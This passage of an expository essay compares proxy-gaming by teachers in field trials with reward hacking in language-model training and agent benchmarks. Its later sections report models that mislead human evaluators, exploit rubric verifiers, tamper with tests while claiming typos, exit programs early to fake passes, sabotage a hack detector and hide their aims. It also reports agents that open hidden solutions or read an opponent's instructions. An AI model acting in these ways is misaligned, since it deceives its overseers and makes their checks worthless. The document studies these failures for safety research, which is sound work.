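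In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, also graded teachers in the Kenyan schools, as part of a trial. It offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools chosen at random from 100 weak ones. The prizes went to the 24 of these schools whose pupils in grades 4 to 8 scored best, or improved most, on the government's district exams. They included suits, tea sets and bed linen, and were worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a typical month's salary.

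A school can raise its average by keeping weak pupils away from the exam, so the charity's prize formula penalized absences. A pupil who had enrolled at the start but didn't sit the exam counted as 15 out of 100 in most subjects, less than a pupil could expect from guessing, and as zero in English. The charity hoped this would encourage teachers to stop pupils dropping out.

By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula, but their dropout rate was the same as other schools'. Exam participation rose by seven percentage points because more of the pupils who were already enrolled sat the exam, which cost a family about two dollars.

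The formula made it attractive to enter more pupils for the exams. A pupil who sat the exams scored 38 on average, and an absent one counted as about 13 across all subjects, so one extra candidate was worth about 25 points. The average score of those who sat the exams rose by less than two points, so one extra candidate added as much to the school's total as that improvement did across fifteen pupils. Glewwe and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the schools' gain on the formula to participation alone.

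The remaining third came from higher exam scores, but these may not have reflected much extra learning. The charity also wrote its own test, which did not count towards the prizes. By the second year this test mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks instead of choosing from a list. The estimated effect on this test was close to zero. Pupils in the prize schools did better on its few hard multiple-choice questions than on the rest, probably because their teachers had taught them never to leave one unanswered. Headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions. Teachers came to school no more often than before, and although 75 per cent of those surveyed said they set more homework because of the scheme, their pupils reported no increase. The prize schools' lead on the formula disappeared in the year after the prizes stopped.

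This is close to a textbook case of Goodharting, except that Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that anything got worse. In the multitask model, incentives do harm when rewarded and unrewarded work compete for the same effort. These teachers were missing a fifth of their working days, so they may well have had effort to spare and could have added the extra sessions without cutting other teaching. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out moderate gains in real learning, and the difference between the effects on the two tests isn't itself statistically significant.

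### Teachers who changed the answers

In Chicago the stakes were higher and the proxy was easier to manipulate. From 1996 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. If a school on probation didn't improve enough, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up. School staff collected the answer sheets and cleaned up stray pencil marks before sending them off, so teachers could easily change answers.

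*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for two signs that staff had cheated on pupils' tests. The first is an unusually large gain in a class's scores that is followed by a small one the next year, because the first gain didn't come from learning. The second is an odd pattern of answers, such as half the class giving the same run of correct answers to hard questions in the middle of the test. The two signs are only weakly related in honest classrooms, so an excess of classrooms with both is evidence of cheating. From more than 40,000 classroom-years of data, Jacob and Levitt estimated that staff cheated in 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year.

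The true figure is probably higher. When they tested their method by changing six answers for half the students in a class, it caught the change less than 60 per cent of the time. But when they simulated a good teacher who had produced the same gain honestly, it flagged the class only 2 per cent of the time.

In spring 2002 the city let them retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the regular exam, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The table gives the average gain since the previous spring, first as the regular exam measured it and then as the retest did. (The average gain on the regular exam across the city was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths.)

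| Classrooms | Reading, exam | Reading, retest | Maths, exam | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |

On the maths exam, the most suspicious classrooms and the apparently excellent ones had nearly the same gains, so rewarding the top scores would have rewarded both. The third group of classrooms looked average on the exam, but their students had learned much less than average. Their teachers had apparently used the proxy to hide neglect. Grading may not eliminate slop if workers can fake a passing grade with less effort than it takes to earn one.

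Cheating was also more common where the incentives were stronger. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1 per cent. Cheating didn't change in classrooms well above average, where neither policy posed much of a threat. It was 65 per cent less likely in classrooms that combined two grades, probably because a teacher would have had to keep track of two sets of answers, and about 50 per cent more likely where teachers gave the exam to their own pupils.

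Jacob and Levitt thought better security could stop most of this cheating at fairly low cost, but they were less hopeful about gaming in general. Other researchers had found schools serving more calories on test days and suspending disruptive pupils during the exam period. Jacob and Levitt also cited several studies in which accountability policies like Chicago's appear to have raised achievement, so the cheating doesn't show that the exams did more harm than good.

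### Pay for turning up

In September 2003 Seva Mandir began to pay some of its teachers for attendance. This worked much better than the Kenyan prizes, even though attendance seems a cruder measure of teaching than an exam score, since a teacher can attend every day and teach nothing.

In 57 randomly chosen schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, using a camera with a tamper-proof date and time function. A day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Teachers in these schools earned 500 rupees a month regardless of attendance, plus 50 rupees for each day that counted beyond the tenth. Teachers in another 56 schools still earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

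Teacher absence in the camera schools fell to 21 per cent, half the rate in the comparison schools. When surprise visitors found a school open, the teacher was equally likely to be teaching in both groups, so teachers hadn't made up for the extra days by doing less on each. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests that didn't affect anyone's pay. After two and a half years, they were ten percentage points more likely to have moved to a formal school, which required passing a competency test.

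Duflo and colleagues suggest that attendance might be enough because, if the main sacrifice in the job is giving up the day to get there, a teacher who has already come loses little by teaching. Teachers also had few ways to cheat. On 1,337 days the researchers had both a photographic record and a surprise visit. The photographs qualified while the teacher was away in the middle of the day in only 4 per cent of these cases. Visitors more commonly found the school open on a day for which the teacher earned no credit, often because the photographs were taken too close together.

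The trial also offers some evidence on whether grading destroys the care people had before. In the two-effort example, a small drop in the agent's own care cancelled the benefit of a light grade. Duflo and colleagues used data from the camera schools to model the teachers' daily choice to work. With the bonus set to zero, the model predicted attendance close to that of the comparison schools. If the bonus had badly eroded the teachers' other reasons for coming, the prediction should have been lower.

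Teachers did respond to the exact terms of the contract. A teacher who had worked only five days by the 21st could no longer earn a bonus that month, and attendance among such teachers jumped when the next month began. The camera schools' advantage also shrank over time, but four years after the start, attendance was still 72 per cent with cameras and 61 per cent without.

### Exam pay that reached other subjects

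Paying teachers for exam results has sometimes worked better than it did in Kenya. Glewwe and colleagues describe early results from another randomised trial in India, in which Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman studied bonuses for teachers whose pupils improved their test scores. As in Kenya, scores and preparation sessions went up and attendance stayed the same. But the pupils also did better on questions in an unfamiliar format that tested their understanding of the concepts, and in subjects for which their teachers earned no bonus.

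This result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the dilemma, in which teachers move effort from the unpaid subjects to the paid ones and scores in the unpaid subjects should fall. The two kinds of effort may instead help each other, since a child who reads better can learn more from a science book. Glewwe and colleagues are more cautious because some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple-choice, so pupils might have carried over only exam technique.

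They also raise a possible argument against light grading. A small prize based on the whole school's average may motivate only the easiest response, such as getting more pupils to sit the exam, while a larger bonus based on a teacher's own pupils may motivate harder and more useful work. Two programmes in Israel are consistent with this. One rewarded schools for their average performance and raised test scores but not results on the matriculation exam. A later one offered much larger prizes to individual teachers and raised weak students' pass rates on that exam by 7 to 18 percentage points.

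The results of a teacher incentive programme in Kentucky don't fit so well. The programme was associated with gains of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that decided the rewards, but much smaller gains on another test. None of these three studies was a randomised trial, and the programmes differed in more than the size of the prize, so we can't tell from them whether strong or weak incentives are safer.

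### When proxies work for people

Attendance was a better proxy than exam scores because of what teachers had to do to raise it. The easiest way to earn credit in Rajasthan was to open the school, gather at least eight children and stay for five hours, which is most of what the pupils needed from the teacher. In Kenya the easiest way to do better under the formula was to get another pupil to sit the exam, and in Chicago it was to erase a wrong answer. A proxy works when the easiest way to raise it also improves the work. It isn't enough for the proxy to reflect quality before it is rewarded, as exam scores in Chicago surely did, at least roughly, before 1996.

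For the phone-ban review, the foundation could therefore ask how a tired author would earn the fee with the least effort. If the foundation counts citations, the easiest way is to copy references. If it instead picks three studies at random and questions the author about their flaws, the easiest way to pass is probably to read the studies.

How hard it is to cheat outright also matters, and an employer can often make cheating harder without finding a better proxy. Chicago's exam measured the same skills in mixed-grade classrooms as in others, but staff cheated less in the mixed-grade ones. Seva Mandir's cameras would have been nearly useless if teachers could have reset the date.

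How much a grade can add depends on the worker's own motives. The Shanghai students were apparently trying hard already, so paying them made almost no difference, while the Americans could still try harder. Motives probably also limit how far people exploit a bad grade. Staff in most Chicago classrooms could have altered answers, but Jacob and Levitt found no sign that they did. Even if some cheating went undetected, many of those teachers must have had reasons to stay honest that didn't come from the city's incentives.

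Later inspection is the most valuable condition and the hardest to arrange. The Chicago retest separated good teachers from cheats who had looked alike on the first exam. The city then used the results to discipline staff, which presumably gave others a reason to be careful. In Kenya, only a second test, unconnected to the prizes, cast doubt on how much the pupils had learned. The scheme looked like a success by the prize formula, most of the teachers liked it, and 67 per cent of those surveyed reported more cooperation.

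That second test was possible because reading and arithmetic are fairly easy to test if somebody pays for it. There is no equivalent test for a strategy memo. Years later, its reader may know whether the strategy worked, but not whether a better memo would have changed the outcome. All of these studies cover the easier end of hard-to-measure work, where researchers could eventually find out how good the work had been.

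### From teachers to language models

The fact that most Chicago teachers did not alter answer sheets is weak evidence that a language model in training would pass up an easy way to cheat. Teachers who cheat risk their careers and may have to face colleagues who think it shameful, whereas a model has no career to protect, and the grading may be changing whatever norms it has.

Unlike models, human workers also gain free time by doing less. Kenyan teachers could spend a missed day on their farms, and American students could rest. The high absence rates in Kenya and Rajasthan therefore don't predict that an ungraded model will neglect its work in the same way, though it may still produce weak work for other reasons.

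Models may also find the flaws in a grade faster than human workers do. In Kenya, some teachers didn't fully realise until the first prize-giving that absent pupils hurt their chances, and the participating schools' lead on the prize formula grew from 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations the following year. Those teachers had only two exam rounds to learn from, while RL can give a model many more scored attempts. The schools' lead on the formula disappeared when the prizes ended, but a trick that a model learned in training can persist after the grading stops.

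Inspection is the one condition that may be easier to meet with models than with human workers. Chicago could retest only a small fraction of its classrooms, and Seva Mandir had struggled for years to send enough visitors to remote villages. A developer can give the same model the same task a hundred times, vary the details, and withhold some of the checks from training. This costs far less than revisiting a school, but someone must still be able to recognise good work.

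## Experiments that train language models on flawed grades

To measure how a flawed grade affects a model, researchers need a better grade to compare it with, and hard-to-measure work doesn't have one. Most experiments therefore use tasks with known answers or treat a stronger model's judgement as the truth. Researchers can then see the score diverge from quality during training.

### Pushing a learned grade too far

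Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, which is a proxy for quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a language model can be optimised against such a proxy before its answers get worse. Human comparisons would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its score, the *gold score*, as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate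 the large one, using up to 90,000 labelled pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of the small models and tracked the gold score.

They expressed the amount of optimisation as a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which describes how far the mix of answers has moved from what the original model would give. It is zero if nothing has changed. When someone generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it equals log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. The formulas use its square root, d. For this best-of-n selection, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

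true reward = d(α − βd)

where α describes how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain is 0.9 at d = 1 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. At d = 10 nothing is left of it, and beyond that the answers are worse than if nobody had optimised at all. If β doubles, the peak comes at d = 2.5 and is half as high. In the experiments the small reward model's own score kept rising after the gold score had turned down, so it gave no warning.

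Best-of-n selection applies fairly mild pressure. In the made-up case, reaching d = 5 would require choosing from about 200 billion answers. With a thousand answers, the gain is 1.8 and still growing. RL can move a model much further from where it started. Under RL, the gold score followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), and the same improvement required a much larger KL divergence than with best-of-n.

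Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they did barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, but Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes.

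Independent bell-curve noise can't cause the downturn, so these reward models must have had other kinds of error. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the answers outside the range that the reward model learned from.

One remedy is to collect fresh labels as the model changes. If α and β stay the same across rounds and the distances add up, splitting the RL training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve but didn't test it. The result gives some support to Leike's hope of repeatedly improving a rubric, provided somebody can judge the new outputs correctly.

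Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length, a likely cause of the overoptimisation, didn't eliminate it and may have made it worse.

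In these experiments the gold score is right by definition. Real raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and a reward model that imitated them perfectly would reward such answers too.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to exploit this weakness in people. It used programming problems and questions about long passages, both of which have known answers. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), and for each question the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice.

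The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models with standard RLHF. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

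| Task and training grade | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | Evaluators' errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

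Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. After training, evaluators in the first set-up chose wrongly between two answers 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators weren't being lazy.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves mid-argument. Their code became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the benchmark's full test set. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58 per cent but failed the evaluator's first test.

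This is slop from an easily pleased grader, produced without anyone asking for deception. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more correct and their mistakes misled people much less often, so the flawed grade was probably to blame rather than RL itself. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had almost perfectly caught another model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance here.

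How far this result extends depends heavily on the time limits. Three minutes is very little for a passage of that length, and the evaluators were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time even before the model had this training. The study doesn't show how much more time they would have needed to recognize the trained model's wrong answers. Its models are also small and now old. But the foundation's expert, who spends ten minutes on a long review, is in much the same position as these evaluators.

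### Rubrics and the models that apply them

A rubric might seem to fix this by replacing an overall impression with many small questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this at the data company Scale AI. In rubric-based RL, a verifier model reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is

R = (weights of desirable features present + weights of undesirable features absent) / (sum of all weights)

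where every weight counts as a positive number. Suppose the phone-ban review earns 3 points for reporting an effect size, 2 for discussing three randomised trials and 1 for a plain summary, and another 2 for containing no invented references. A draft with the effect size and the trials but no summary, and with one invented reference, gets 5/8, or 0.625. If the verifier misses the invention, the draft gets 7/8.

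Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. They trained it on each subject twice, once with a cheap, weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a more expensive, strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). For evaluation only, they used a reference panel of three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the model's answers before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92 per cent in both subjects.

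The *exploitation rate* tracks reward hacking at each checkpoint (a saved version of the model, here every 25 training steps). It is the share, by weight, of the criteria the verifier has just started to credit that all three panel judges reject. If the newly credited criteria are worth 10 points and all three judges reject criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40 per cent.

| Subject and verifier | Exploitation rate |
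|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the share of new credits that are wrong is better evidence of hacking than the share itself. An unreliable verifier will change some verdicts at random between checkpoints, and many of the resulting new credits will be wrong even if the model has learned nothing. Such random errors don't explain why the share climbs as training goes on. In medicine, it climbed by a similar amount, about 25 points, when the researchers trained models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the rise isn't limited to one small model.

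Training on the weak verifier's grades still improved the model by two other measures, though stopping earlier would have improved it more. When the panel applied the same medical rubrics, the model's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of training, then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the run with the strong verifier ended at 0.316. The weak verifier's own score kept rising, so it didn't show this decline.

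Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that can be computed from the model itself, without the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The method still needs a rubric, and it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

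In the same experiment, the panel gave the original model 0.75 on the medical rubrics when its prompt included the criteria. That was about twice the highest score reached by training with the weak verifier when the prompt left them out. The original model could already do most of what the rubrics required, so if there is a good rubric for a particular job, showing it to the model may help more than training on thousands of others.

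The verifiers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer merely implied, and accepted text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. Across more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria, the weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

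### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect verifier could reward the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it.

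Without the rubric, the judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is the balance of criteria in the rubrics. About 90 per cent of their weight is for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9 per cent is for avoiding errors or unwanted material. This is understandable, since listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of the content criteria that the model met, by weight, rose from 28 to 43 per cent, while the share of the avoidance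 criteria it met fell slightly.

The longer answers contained more false claims, and this seems to be mostly because they made more claims of every kind. Answers that met more of the content criteria had more errors but not a higher error rate per claim. A reader looking for a particular fact is more likely to find it, but someone who reads the whole answer takes in more mistakes. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether retraining a model with more penalties in the rubric would help.

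The judges working "without a rubric" still had some instructions. The prompt asked them to score conciseness, count false claims, and rate an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a sensible way to judge medical advice, but it steers the judges towards a comparison that the original model wins. A patient's doctor might prefer the longer answer. Differences in taste are a less plausible explanation for the drop in factual correctness than for the drop in conciseness.

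The same trained model also lost on HealthBench's questions, but by much less, with an average overall rating of 4.41 against 4.64. So the size of the loss depends a good deal on the questions.

A stronger verifier reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the judges preferred the trained model to the original only 37.6 per cent of the time. Better verification is therefore worthwhile, but it only helps ensure that the model deserves the points it gets. A developer who wants shorter and more accurate answers still has to find a way to reward them.

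All of these findings also depend on a panel of models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge's grades with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. On a standard measure of agreement (macro-F1, where 100 is perfect), the panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong verifier 80, and the weak verifier about 75. The experiment therefore gives little reason to trust the panel over the strong verifier when they disagree, and some of the "exploitation" in the strong runs may be the panel's error. The contrast between weak and strong verifiers is more reliable, although it rests on one training run per set-up.

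### Planting the flaw on purpose

When a real verifier fails, many biases act at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid some of this confusion by planting a single known bias. One judge model scores an answer against the rubric as usual, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds an irrelevant feature. The feature may be certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. Training uses the sum of the two scores, but the researchers can track each one separately.

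They trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on instruction-following and health questions with each of the four biases. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to earn the bonus, and the sum of the bonus and the rubric score kept rising while the rubric score itself fell or stalled. In the other two, it never learned to. RL can only reinforce behavior that the model happens to try, and perhaps it rarely produced the rewarded features in those runs, since blessings are uncommon in answers to ordinary instructions and the rewarded layout is uncommon in health advice.

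The model found the biases at different times, from step 68 for blessings in health answers to step 478 for self-praise in instruction following. It found a bias sooner if, early in training, the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers anyway. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, so at first the rubric score worked against it. With only six runs, this is tentative evidence that the most dangerous flaws in a grade are those that reward features common in good answers.

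Wang and colleagues then tested the models on separate benchmarks, which allows an unusually direct comparison between a flawed grade and none:

| RL training | Instruction following | Health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric judge without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | not hacked |
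| Bonus for blessings | not hacked | 43.2 |

For instruction following, RL with any of the three hacked grades left the model worse than no RL. For health, RL with a grade that added either a bonus for certain words or a bonus for blessings still left the model slightly better than no RL, probably because it had more to learn from the health rubric. A clean grade raised the health score by 4.6 points and the instruction-following score by only 1.6, so the bias had much less improvement to cancel out in instruction following.

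The developer of the model in the first row had already trained it to be useful, so it differs from an ungraded author on a flat fee. The comparison is about whether to add another round of grading to a decent model. Flaws in real grades may also be smaller than a half-point bonus, or harder to spot.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches the training logs for the step where hacking began. The agent was given only questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, and it found the right region in all six runs, missing the reference intervals by 11 steps in total. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed three of the six. Comparing early answers with late ones seems to help, because a habit such as self-praise is easier to recognize across many answers than in one.

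### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose a simple remedy. At each training step they remove a random part of the rubric before computing the reward, always keeping at least three criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy list to look "well-organised", then raises the reward only on some of the steps. They grade all the answers being compared for one question with the same shortened rubric, so the comparison stays fair.

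On average the model still gains from the trick, because dropout doesn't change the expected direction of training, but it does add noise. An answer that leads its rivals on one heavily weighted criterion loses its whole advantage when dropout removes that criterion, while an answer that is a little better on ten criteria loses little of its advantage. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows broad improvement, but they offer this as an intuition and haven't shown that it is the mechanism.

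They trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, then tested them on different benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about twenty times as much. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the weak verifier's score kept rising to 72 per cent.

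| 8-billion-parameter model | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised scores by about 2 points late in medical training and 7 in science, with almost no downside. The smaller models mostly gained too, but less evenly, and one gained nothing in medicine when half the criteria were dropped. Dropping 60 per cent was slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similar criteria together helped further, because otherwise a near-copy of the missing criterion still rewards the trick. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

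Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the score still fell by about 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who could occasionally run the stronger judge would do far better by stopping at the peak, which was about 10 points above any score that dropout preserved. Dropout is most useful to someone who has to keep training without a trustworthy judge. It can't help with qualities that no criterion covers, since every random selection of criteria leaves them out. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences could be luck.

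### Cheating that spreads

In the experiments described so far, flawed grades harmed only the work they were meant to improve. Training on them might also teach a model that it is the sort of system that cheats, and change how it behaves in other situations. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025).

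Researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by RL on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be exploitable. One trick ends a program early with a code that signals success, so the system records a pass even though the tests never finished. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At around the same point in training, it also began to show deception, sabotage and cooperation with malicious users in tests, though it had not been trained on any of these behaviours. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved reasoning about how to hide its real aims. When they asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

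Ordinary RLHF on chat questions made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did more varied safety training.

The most surprising remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model in its RL instructions that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in over 99 per cent of cases, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The proposed explanation is that cheating is linked with other bad behaviour in internet text, so a model that learns to cheat against its instructions learns the other behaviour too. On this account, cheating no longer implies bad character when the instructions permit it.

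Inoculation removes only some of the reasons to prefer no grade to a flawed one. It may stop a flawed grade from spoiling the model's behaviour elsewhere, but the model still fakes its results on the graded work, so that work is worthless. It also requires the developer to suspect that the grade can be hacked. The experiment is weak evidence that rubric hacking spreads in the same way, because it used coding tasks, where cheating is obvious to a person who looks. A model that slowly learns to write longer medical answers may never do anything that resembles cheating in the text it learned from.

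*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) comes a little closer to hard-to-measure work. It fine-tuned models on examples of gaming the grade in harmless tasks, including short pieces of writing, and found that GPT-4.1 then misbehaved in unrelated ways. But the models learned the hacks from finished examples instead of discovering them through RL.

Later critics questioned whether such remedies remove the misalignment or only hide it. A model trained with an inoculation prompt but tested without one may have learned to behave badly only when the prompt is present. Maxime Riché and nielsrolf raised this kind of problem in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (February 2026). *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. The Anthropic model that behaved well in chat but not as an agent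 fits this description. To check whether inoculation worked, researchers would therefore need to test the model in situations that closely resemble its training, such as a coding task with a grading script in view.

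## Tests of AI agents on hard, impossible and loosely specified tasks

A high score is poor evidence of honest work if the agent had a way to cheat. To measure cheating, researchers build tasks on which honest and cheating agents get visibly different results. They can make the task impossible, so that any agent that passes must have cheated, or plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it. They can also score the work again with a check the agent never sees, much as Chicago retested its classrooms. The foundation could test the author of its phone-ban review in all three ways, by asking for a summary of a trial that doesn't exist, leaving a rival's finished review in a shared folder, and looking up three of the references without warning.

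### Impossible tasks

ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini released in 2025, turns ordinary programming tasks into impossible ones by making the tests conflict. One test might require 0001 in an output where another requires 0003. The instructions forbid the agent to change the tests, so the right response is to report the contradiction. Agents often delete the failing test instead, or write code that produces the expected answer for that test alone.

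In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3.6-27B many times on two of these tasks, both based on real bugs in an astronomy library. It tampered with the tests in 97 per cent of runs on one task and 41 per cent on the other, so a model's cheating rate can vary widely within one benchmark. It often justified the edit by claiming that the test contained a typo. The instructions had ruled out such edits. A developer might still welcome the correction, but an agent that makes it without saying so leaves the developer thinking the original job is done.

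Impossible tasks don't show what agents do when they could also have passed honestly. Planted shortcuts can.

### Planted shortcuts

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built Hack-Verifiable TextArena by adding shortcuts to text games such as Wordle. The agent gets a small file system with each game. A hidden file may contain the solution, or the game's source code may have a bug that the agent can exploit. In two-player games, the agent may find its opponent's instructions, or a file that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads. Software flags each hack, so nobody has to interpret what the agent did.

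Roth and colleagues had five models play Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty. Longer games give an agent more time to come across the planted files, which could explain part of the rise. This fits Wordle less well, because they made that game harder by allowing fewer guesses.

Telling the agents to follow the rules reduced hacking, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, but some models still hacked. Threatening to replace agents if they lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under pressure. When agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, those that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

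Roth and colleagues then tested 12 models on 21 games. On average, the models hacked in 17.2 per cent of three-game runs, with rates ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model's rate also depended heavily on the kind of hack. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of runs but opened the hidden solution in only 10 per cent, while Grok opened the solution in 56 per cent and read the instructions in 26 per cent. The measure is a little harsh because it treats opening the solution file as a hack even if the agent was only looking around and never used the answer.

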